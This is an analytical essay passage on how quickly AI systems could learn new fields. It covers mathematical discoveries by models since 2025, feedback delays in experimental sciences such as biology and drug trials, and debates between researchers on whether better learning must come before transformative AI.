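In the earlier estimate, a machine with a speed-up of 50 could learn geometry within a day if it was at least 42 per cent as sample-efficient as a person. Present models seem to be near 100 per cent when translating with the books open, but most of the models in CL-bench solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks on new mathematical formalisms. That score can't be converted into a sample efficiency without knowing how well people do on the same tasks and how long they take.

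A single value may also be misleading for a whole subject, because small failures add up. Suppose a book has ten chapters, each of which relies on all the earlier ones, and a model has a 90 per cent chance of learning each chapter well enough to continue. Its chance of getting through the book is about 35 per cent. Students don't learn every chapter properly either, but they usually notice when they are lost and go back. A model that does this reliably could get through the whole book even if it often misunderstood a chapter the first time, but a model that doesn't might never finish, however fast it runs.

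The estimate's values of 1 and 0.01 therefore both remain possible for present models learning a full course in geometry. A value close to 1 is plausible for a short, clearly written set of rules, but the value is probably much lower for a book of over 100,000 tokens in which everything builds on what came before. Most of these results come from models from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may learn better than this suggests.

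No published experiment seems to have timed a model learning a mathematical field that was absent from its training data. CL-bench includes new mathematics but measures success, not time, and the *Continual Learning Exam* records hours but tests learning from experience, not from a textbook. A test that changed a few definitions in ordinary geometry would be easy to prepare, but a model that knew the ordinary version would only have to learn the changes. A better test would use an entirely new field and compare the model with mathematics students taking the same course. That would take more work, because someone would have to invent the field and write the textbook, and ten students on a 150-hour course would spend 1,500 hours in total.

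## From knowing a field to producing new results in it

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, has taught a graduate course on general relativity at Stanford, and he used to give its old final exam to language models. In *Adam Brown*, a 2024 interview, he told Patel that models had scored zero three years earlier and done about as well as a weak student one year earlier. In the months just before the interview, they had started to get nearly everything right, so he was retiring the test.

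Brown had never published the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. He says physics problems usually require turning a description in words into a mathematical question and then solving it, and the models could do both. He allows that the exam may be easy for a graduate course. The three years are also the time developers took to get from models that failed the exam to models that passed it, not the time any one model took to learn relativity. The subject would have been in the pretraining data for all of these models.

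In the same interview, Patel said that a reasonably bright person who had memorised almost every field should be able to make simple connections between them. If one paper links magnesium to some process in the brain, and another links that process to headaches, then magnesium might cure headaches. Patel saw no discoveries of this kind from models, though they had read far more than any person. Brown agreed that a person who had read and retained as much might be stronger than the models. He compared them to chess programs, which examine many more positions than a human player of equal strength because they are worse at judging each one.

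Part of the explanation may be the number of possible connections. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which yield nothing useful. To combine two findings, a model has to consider them together, which it may never do even if it has read both papers. At one second per pair, a single copy would need almost 16,000 years to go through them all. A million copies would need only about six days, but they would still have to recognise the few pairs worth pursuing.

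Abram Demski ran into what looks like the same problem on a smaller scale with category theory. Models explained the textbook well but then made basic errors on slightly unusual questions. In his 2025 debate with Tsvi, he leans towards thinking that models answer too quickly because they imitate how knowledgeable people sound. If so, training them to reason step by step and admit uncertainty should help. He also considers a more pessimistic explanation, that models can handle only questions close to the examples they have seen.

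On the optimistic explanation, a model could discover a great deal without any leap of imagination. Demski adopts the term "deductive closure" for everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. He thinks a system that could reach all of it would answer questions better than any human expert. Models may also be able to go beyond deduction. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code.

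### Open problems since 2025

Some early reports of discoveries by models were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding those papers was useful, but it did not produce new mathematics.

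Other results from 2025 were new. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs, then varies them and keeps the best. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thinks an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team took a day or two for each, though they weren't experts in many of the fields.

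Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open for 42 years, whether a method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on that point. The model kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and fed them back to the model. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

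In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions using their models. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

An OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős about the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with a maker of mathematics videos, Patel accepts that this is the kind of discovery he had asked for in his challenge, and admits that he is now changing his standard.

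Tao was still cautious in the spring of 2026. He told Quanta Magazine that AI systems were like jumping robots that could get over a wall too high for a person but were nowhere near the Mount Everests of mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI said its model worked on the solution for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and checking it.

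How much of this the model did by itself is in dispute. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they are true, the 88-hour figure excludes a lot of human groundwork.

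### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. Mathematicians had not confirmed either claim when IBTimes Australia published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that month.

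In late November 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof is strong evidence, but only for the formal version of the theorem, so someone still has to confirm that this version means the same as the claim in the manuscript. For example, if the formal version assumes conditions that nothing can satisfy, the computer will accept a proof of any conclusion.

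The remaining results depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age reports that a senior colleague could not understand the one on a favourite problem of his.

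OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours per success, which is still very little for problems that had been open for decades.

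Patel's 2024 puzzle no longer describes the best systems, at least in mathematics, even if a fair number of the proofs turn out to be wrong. Models passed Brown's exam in late 2024 and were contributing new theorems about a year later.

### Choosing the question

In nearly all these cases, the model had a definite question to answer. Patel suggests two harder tests for the future: posing interesting problems, and inventing concepts that create or unify fields.

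Models may already be posing some of the research questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions and suspected that the model came up with them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked, Infobae reports.

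It is harder to tell whether a new question or concept is any good. In one project that Quanta Magazine describes, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of card shuffles that maximised a certain measure of complexity. When they studied the program it had written, they realised that it was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had noticed in about 50 years of work on the subject. The mathematicians, rather than AlphaEvolve, recognised that the cubes were worth knowing about.

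Recognition can take far longer than that. Sanderson's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange was looking for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. For four letters, the expression

(a + b)(c + d)

takes only three different values, however one rearranges the letters, and this makes it possible to reduce an equation of the fourth degree to one of the third. The same trick for the fifth degree would need an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values over all 120 arrangements, and there is none. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion by a different route, which became group theory.

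A grader who checked only whether the problem was solved would have given Abel and Galois the same mark. Galois might even have got a lower mark, because he explained his work badly and the academy rejected his papers. Patel points out that it took about a century to see how valuable Galois's concept was in fields such as physics and cryptography. Developers who train a model by rewarding success cannot wait that long to give the reward. They could instead ask mathematicians to rate new concepts, but the mathematicians of Galois's time rated his poorly.

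Sanderson doubts that this ability will ever show up in benchmark scores. He expects to see it when mathematicians start saying that a model helped them decide what to work on.

### Models with a historical cut-off

One way to avoid the long wait is to use a discovery whose value is already known. In *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf proposes testing a model on a discovery that cannot have been in its training data, a modern equivalent of special relativity, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions. He calls the design of such a benchmark an open question and notes that most models have been trained on virtually everything people have written. First Proof was a mild version of this idea because its questions were new to the models, but the organisers still chose them.

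For general relativity, developers would have to train a model only on texts from before 1907, when Einstein first connected gravity with acceleration. They would need to exclude later editions, modern introductions to old books and misdated scans, since a single footnote about curved space could ruin the experiment. They would also have much less text to train on than usual, so the model might fail because it had never learned to reason well rather than because it lacked Einstein's insight.

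The instructions could also reveal the answer. Asking the model what follows if a falling person cannot feel gravity would give it the idea that Einstein called his happiest thought. Asking it to improve on Newton's theory is a fairer test, but still reveals that the theory needs improving.

Brown worries most about how to score new theories. He asked Patel how a computer that had produced special relativity would have known that the theory was a good one. He does not think fit with the data is enough. When astronomers first put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, the new theory fitted the observations no better than the old one. A system that looked only for the best fit would have kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits.

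Attempts at general relativity are easier to score than attempts at most theories. A candidate has to agree with Newton when gravity is weak and account for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, which astronomers had measured well before 1907. It also has to predict how far starlight bends as it passes the sun, which nobody had yet measured in 1907. Einstein first predicted only half the correct bending, because he calculated it before he had the full theory.

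Einstein's route also suggests how to give partial credit. A model that started from pre-1907 texts and got only as far as describing gravity with a metric would have shown considerable invention, even if it then chose the wrong field equations, as Einstein did at first.

### Whether more thinking could replace Einstein's insight

Brown says that students on his ten-week course understand general relativity better than Einstein did after ten years. For this theory, discovery took about fifty times as long as learning does now. At the same ratio, the machine in the earlier estimate, which learned differential geometry in about ten hours, would need about three weeks for a discovery of this kind. The comparison is rough because Einstein had other work during those years and Brown's students have other courses. The ratio is also based on one success, so it leaves out the people who searched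 for a theory and never found one.

Brown thinks that many copies could speed up the search. In a second interview with Patel, in 2026, he said that general relativity needed very few facts, among them that nothing travels faster than light and that an object's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it. If only a limited number of ideas are worth trying from those facts, developers could assign a different one to each copy. For example, one copy might have to take that proportionality very seriously, while another might have to give up the idea that distant events can happen at the same time.

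This works only while the number of options stays small. Suppose the physics of 1905 rested on 100 assumptions. There are 4,950 ways to give up two of them, and a few thousand copies could explore them all. But there are about 75 million ways to give up five, and something would have to pick out the promising theories from a very large number of strange ones. Brown himself calls general relativity an extreme case in which physicists got very lucky. He says string theorists have tried to repeat Einstein's success with almost no help from experiments, and that this can work only if very few theories are mathematically consistent.

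Scott Aaronson's simulated Einstein relies on speed instead. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Ernest Davis, who had taken part in the exchange behind it, expects that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Davis accepts that an Einstein sped up a thousandfold would finish his 1905 papers within a day and general relativity within a week, but he doubts that anyone can be confident about what such an Einstein would do next. Aaronson thinks it would be radical to claim that Einstein would have added little more, even with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge.

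The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* attributes new results to insight. It argues that around Einstein's level, a small improvement in intelligence produces a large improvement in results, because Einstein achieved far more than other physics professors even though his brain was built and trained much like theirs. If this is right, a slightly better model could be more useful than a million extra copies of the existing one.

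One reader replied that Einstein may have been only slightly ahead of his rivals, since whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, even if the runner-up might have made it a year later. David Hilbert's pursuit of the same field equations in 1915 fits this objection, but it also fits the view that Einstein's real advantage was in choosing what to work on, because Hilbert joined in only after Einstein had spent years on the problem. Another reader suggested that evolution never tuned most people's brains for abstract physics, so a small change could make an unusually large difference. Developers already tune AI models for abstract reasoning, which would leave less to gain from a similar change.

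Wolf gives the most weight to choosing the question, partly because of his own experience. He was a top student who could predict what would be in an exam, and as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was an average researcher. He found it very hard to question what he had learned. Special relativity, by contrast, starts by assuming that light has the same speed for every observer, which went against common sense. Wolf concluded in 2025 that AI companies were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries".

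The counterexample on unit distances does not fit this view well. Brown suggests that people may have failed to disprove the conjecture because they believed it was true, while a model will work on something that looks hopeless. A mathematician who spends five years on the wrong side of a conjecture may lose their career, but a company with many copies of a model can assign some to prove it and others to disprove it. However, this only works for assumptions that somebody has written down, and before Einstein nobody had listed whether simultaneity is absolute as an open problem.

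Against Aaronson, *Einstein-Years* cites the thirty or so years Einstein spent on a unified theory without success. This is a problem both for thinking faster and for running more copies. At a thousand times normal speed, the two and a half years he lost to the wrong field equations would have taken 22 hours. His work on a unified theory would have taken eleven days but still produced nothing useful. *Einstein-Years* argues that a century of Einstein's thought would not have found the Standard Model, the present theory of elementary particles, which many physicists found over a century of work.

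Copies of one model share the same mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for many physicists. Giving them different instructions, as Brown suggests, would add some variety, and so would using models from several companies. But those companies train on much the same texts, so even a very large group of models might overlook the same question.

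## Subjects that need experiments or practice

Differential geometry is an unusually favourable subject for a fast learner, because textbooks contain nearly all of it and students can check their work without experiments. The earlier estimate could therefore set L, the delay while the learner waits for the outside world, to zero. For most other subjects, a rough value is

L ≈ r × t

where r is the number of rounds of feedback that have to come one after another, and t is the time each round takes. A faster thinker still has to wait for t to pass. Extra copies can get more out of each round, but they can't skip a round whose result they need for the next.

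### Ranking subjects by outside feedback

The numbers in this table are guesses for a learner that reads and thinks instantly and wants to master what people in the field already know.

| Subject | Rounds in a row | Length of a round | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential geometry | None | – | None |
| Theoretical physics | Almost none | – | Almost none |
| Software engineering | 500 | 1 minute | 8 hours |
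| Machine learning | 50 | 1 day | 7 weeks |
| Laboratory biology | 20 | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Running a company | 10 | 3 months | 2.5 years |

If the learner also needed ten hours to think, as in the estimate for geometry, it would master software engineering in about 18 hours. In biology, thinking would take up less than 0.2 per cent of the total time, so thinking faster would make no noticeable difference.

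A superintelligence could learn theoretical physics almost as quickly as geometry, because physicists have already recorded the observations that a student needs. The delay comes in testing new theories. Adam Brown told Patel that testing theories of quantum gravity would take particle colliders the size of a galaxy. In condensed matter physics, which studies solids and liquids, he says you often have to do an experiment to find out which theory is correct.

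Software engineers get most of their feedback by running the program, which usually takes seconds or minutes. They wait longer to find out how people use it, or how it behaves alongside older, undocumented systems. Machine learning researchers have to train a model to see whether an idea works. This takes minutes for a small model and months for the largest, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

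Biology experiments are slow because researchers have to wait for living things. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Amodei writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years or even decades.

A company's managers may wait just as long to see the effects of a decision, and those effects are hard to separate from the effects of what competitors and the economy did in the meantime. Managers can test a few things quickly, such as by showing two prices to different visitors on a website, but they can't repeat a year with a different strategy.

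### Waiting for an eclipse

General relativity shows how long a single round can take. Einstein needed few observations to conceive the theory, and he could immediately check its prediction for Mercury's orbit against existing measurements.

The bending of starlight took much longer to test. Astronomers had to photograph stars near the sun during a total eclipse, photograph the same stars at night months earlier or later, and compare their positions. Einstein published his first prediction in 1911, before he had the idea of curved spacetime. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (Crispino and Paolantonio, 2020) gives the prediction as 0.83 arcseconds for a ray that grazes the sun, about half the correct value.

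The astronomer Erwin Freundlich looked for the effect in old eclipse photographs but could not draw any conclusion. Charles Perrine, the director of an Argentine observatory, took cameras to Brazil for the eclipse of 10 October 1912, but it rained. Freundlich was in the Crimea for the next attempt, at the eclipse of 21 August 1914, three weeks after Germany and Russia had gone to war. The Russian authorities imprisoned his team and confiscated its instruments, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 7*. Clouds spoiled the attempts by Perrine and a team from the Lick Observatory in California.

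In November 1915 Einstein doubled his prediction to 1.75 arcseconds. The Lick team tried again in Washington State in June 1918, but was hampered by the loss of equipment it had left in Russia. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) says an early report described the measurements as definitely ruling out Einstein's value. The team never published a formal result.

British astronomers finally measured the Sun's deflection of starlight at the eclipse of 29 May 1919, observing from Sobral in Brazil and the African island of Principe. The Sobral team stayed until July to take comparison photographs, and the results were announced in London on 6 November. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) gives the deflections as 1.98 ± 0.18 arcseconds from the best telescope at Sobral and 1.61 ± 0.45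 from Principe. General relativity predicted 1.75, and a theory in which light has weight but spacetime is flat predicted 0.87.

Einstein waited almost four years between revising his prediction and the announcement of the eclipse results. A very fast thinker could have shortened the five months between the eclipse and the announcement, but would still have had to wait for the eclipse. Physicists did not clearly confirm another of his predictions, that gravity reddens light, until the 1960s.

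Crispino and Paolantonio point out that clear skies in 1912 or 1914 would have proved Einstein wrong. They might also have saved him a lot of time. He mistakenly believed that weak static fields leave space flat, so he missed the half of the bending that comes from the curvature of space around the sun. A measurement of about 1.75 arcseconds in October 1912 would have been strong evidence against that belief. He corrected the mistake by thinking, but that took him another three years.

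### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period.

He lists five factors that can limit the benefit. The first is the speed of the outside world, including cells, hardware and other people. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed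 of light.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year, but open to getting 1,000 years' worth in five to ten. A fixed delay explains the difference, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one. If some experiments have to be done in sequence, a decade may be long enough for them when a single year is not.

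His optimism rests partly on how past discoveries happened. A few researchers made many of the most important ones, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is good evidence that more thinking would have helped, although the right connection always looks easier in hindsight.

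He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, Freundlich had hoped to measure the bending of starlight in daylight, without an eclipse. Astronomers later did something similar with radio telescopes, but first someone had to invent radio astronomy and build the instruments.

### Fewer experiments, or many at once

The strongest objection to giving these limits much weight is that a better thinker may need far fewer rounds of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 16 possible explanations for a result is right. Testing them one at a time takes up to 15 rounds, while experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations take four. Testing 15 explanations at once takes only one round but requires more equipment. None of this helps if the right explanation is missing from the list, or if the researchers can't design the next experiment until they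 have seen the last result.

Better ideas can also make an experiment smaller. A trial that compares two equal groups of patients needs roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of significance. Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, but a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25.

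Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

Simulation can replace some experiments, but it only works out the consequences of what its designers already assume. If Einstein had simulated an eclipse in 1912 with his theory at the time, he would have found starlight bending by 0.83 arcseconds. Engineers can simulate a bridge because they know the relevant laws well. The chemist Michael Levitt says there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

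Some companies simulate patients anyway. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, from October 2026, reports that some simulations take a month or less, compared with years for real trials. One company, BioinvestGPT, shared its predictions for six major trials before the results were known, and five were right. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time.

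### What AI has shortened so far

OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with material from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system reduced the cost per gram by 40 per cent and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

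The laboratory ran an average of about 6,000 reactions per round, which shows how much a laboratory can do in parallel. R&D World says the work took six months, which would be a month per round. Such reactions usually take hours, so most of that month probably went on other things, such as preparing materials and scheduling the robots. Better organisation might shorten each round considerably. The savings are relative to the best earlier method, not to what scientists could have done with the same robots, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed.

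Drug companies also claim to save a lot of time early in development. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that Novo Nordisk now needs about three cycles of designing, making and testing new molecules instead of eight, and that each cycle takes four weeks instead of eight. If the cycles run one after another, the total falls from 64 weeks to about 12, because AI has reduced both r and t. These are the company's own figures, and the year saved is small compared with the 10 to 15 years it can take to bring a drug to market.

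Later stages are much harder to speed up. Insilico Medicine says it used AI to design rentosertib, its treatment for a lung disease. The drug entered the last phase of clinical trials in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and City News Service reports that it should run until the end of 2029. AI might help to recruit patients or analyse the results faster, but the trial will still have to follow each patient through a year of treatment to measure its effects.

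AI could still save time by helping companies choose better drugs to test. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that biotechnology companies built around AI advance 45 per cent of their drugs from the second phase of trials, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. The data are limited, and City News Service cites a 2024 analysis that found no advantage at this stage. As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

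Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis and a board member at Anthropic, expects that AI could shorten average drug development from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes that 12 per cent of drugs entering human trials will win approval, up from 8 per cent, which would mean companies had to test a third fewer candidates for each approved drug. These improvements would be valuable, but they are far smaller than the fiftyfold speed-up that made learning geometry in a few hours plausible.

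### What textbooks leave out

Experimenters also rely on tacit knowledge, which is what they know but have not written down. A cell biologist may see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy, or know which step of a published method never works as described. Geometers have some tacit knowledge too, such as a feel for which coordinates will make a problem easy, but students can pick it up from exercises with answers they can check.

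Some tacit knowledge is easy to put into words once somebody asks. Brown told Patel that Einstein asked an observatory to measure the bending of light from stars near the sun. The director replied that the sun's glare would make this impossible by hiding the stars. Solar astronomers knew this from practice, but Einstein, a theorist, did not. A machine could fill many such gaps by asking experts, or by reading far more than any one theorist could, as long as it realised that something was missing.

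Judgement about data is harder to pass on. In 1919 a second telescope at Sobral gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the value for flat spacetime. Its eclipse photographs were blurred, and the astronomers discarded them because they suspected a fault in the mirror that fed light to the telescope. In 1980 the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded photographs deserved about as much weight as the ones from Principe.

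Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that Earman and Glymour mistook the scatter among the measurements for their total uncertainty. If a faulty mirror distorts every photograph in the same way, the photographs can agree closely and all be wrong. The astronomers had published their measurements and their reasons for rejecting some of them, so Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody could repeat the calculations a century later. Good records can therefore preserve a lot of an expert's judgement.

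Most scientific papers contain less than that. They rarely describe failed attempts, which may be what a beginner needs to know about. Drug companies keep many records of failed attempts to themselves, and some of their scientists say that decades of experience and data give them an advantage over companies like Anthropic, according to Ya Libnan.

Video could show some of what people do without mentioning it, such as how slowly they add a liquid or when they stop to look at a dish. It doesn't show how hard they press or why they stopped. Experts also make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one.

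Supervised practice provides those examples, but each attempt takes time. A robot that needs 200 half-hour attempts to learn a technique will take just over four days. Twenty robots could finish in five hours if they could combine what they learned. Developers could then copy the skill to other robots of the same type, whereas a human technician has to train each apprentice separately.

Automation can make some of these skills unnecessary. In Ginkgo's laboratory, robots handled the liquids and took the measurements, so GPT-5 never had to learn to use a pipette. But engineers had already built a lot of practical knowledge into the equipment, and an unusual experiment might require something the machines cannot do.

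Much of a company's tacit knowledge is about particular people, such as which supplier always delivers late or what a customer really wants when they ask for a discount. A machine that read all the company's messages could learn some of this in an afternoon, but customers and employees would probably still take months to decide whether to trust it.

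## What learning speed implies for the timing of transformative AI

The earlier estimate of ten hours to learn differential geometry is for a machine that nobody has built, and it would be the same whether that machine was built in 2028 or 2080. We therefore can't infer when a superintelligence will exist from how fast it could learn. Learning speed is more relevant to what would happen afterwards, because a machine that can pick up a new field in days could spread through the economy much faster than one that needs a separate training effort for every job.

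The timing of transformative AI also depends on whether AI must learn about as well as people do before it can transform the economy. If it must, somebody first has to invent such a learner. But if developers can train models in advance on nearly everything that matters, transformative AI could arrive while models are still poor learners.

### Whether better learning has to come first

In the debate with Demski, Tsvi takes models' need for so much data as a sign that important ideas are missing, and so he expects longer timelines. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how hard they are to find, so he spreads his probability over a long period. He gives current work at companies like OpenAI less than a 4 per cent chance of leading by 2030 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

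He illustrates the missing skill with how children learn about chairs. He thinks they mostly work out the concept for themselves and attach the word later, whereas a model copies the concept from people who already have it. He also doubts that models can pick up this skill from text, because people rarely write down the false starts and discarded ideas that lead to a discovery.

Demski agrees that if models keep needing this much data, timelines should be longer. He expects developers to fix the problem and cites the BabyLM results. Tsvi is unimpressed by these results because models at the level of GPT-2 are far worse at language than people who have learned from the same amount of text.

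Demski also argues that developers can get around the problem. AI doesn't have to learn like a person to take over much of the routine work in AI research, which would leave researchers more time to look for the missing ideas. He points out that companies have already changed their methods twice. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. From 2022, developers also trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. From 2024, they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit again.

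Tsvi doubts that such help would much more than double the pace of the research that matters. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that is needed, and a lucky one has only one, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He also thinks the companies are mostly working on something else, so doing that research three times as fast would not help.

Since 2025, models have contributed to proofs of open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to argue that they fail at anything truly new. But those models had already received an enormous amount of training, and their results don't show that they learn more from a book than earlier models did. Demski's argument that AI can get around the problem now looks stronger than his argument that the problem is going away.

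### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also thinks something basic is missing. In November 2025 he told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn carries over less reliably to new situations.

Sutskever accepts that an evolutionary head start may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But it doesn't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming well, since our distant ancestors did neither. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, not just better inherited knowledge.

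This argument is good but not conclusive. Mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space or the ability to follow a long chain of social obligations. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce even for someone who understood the principle. He says he has ideas about what the principle is but can't discuss them.

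He expects the current approach to keep improving for some time and then "peter out", with the companies still earning enormous revenues. He forecasts that it will take 5 to 20 years to get a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman.

Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reported that Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI in July 2026, and that nobody outside the company knows what design it is working on. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that one of SSI's investors expected it to launch its first model within days. Unnamed experts thought the model could update its parameters while reading a document.

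That would be a form of continual learning, which current models mostly lack. But the experts were speculating. Even if they are right, lasting changes are only part of what Sutskever says is missing. A model could update itself with every page and still need a hundred times as many pages as a person to learn the same material.

### A learner that arrives without warning

Steven Byrnes, who came up with the example of the million von Neumanns learning about cryptocurrency, doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a different kind of AI that learns roughly the way the brain does.

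Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome and have changed little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their brains evolved for. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet.

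He expects this kind of AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and even train it from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. He thinks researchers would use somewhat better hardware, such as ten data-centre chips, and take the system from a blank start to adult level in a couple of weeks. Since people take twenty or thirty years, the system would learn roughly 500 to 800 times as fast as a person.

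Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimportant until very late, because no one will pay attention until it outdoes language models. After that, he thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 based on language models. He estimates that the same step will take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the lower end, a single training run outdoes language models and reaches superintelligence in the same week.

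Byrnes admits that hugely valuable inventions are rarely made years later than they could have been. One exception he gives is wheels on suitcases. But suitcase makers weren't spending billions of dollars a year looking for better designs, so the example is weak support for the idea that the whole AI industry has overlooked something.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a more specific objection. Researchers will have an inefficient version of a new design before they have an efficient one, and they will probably combine the inefficient version with language models to get something useful. If that version needs a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, it will first become useful on very large clusters of chips. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

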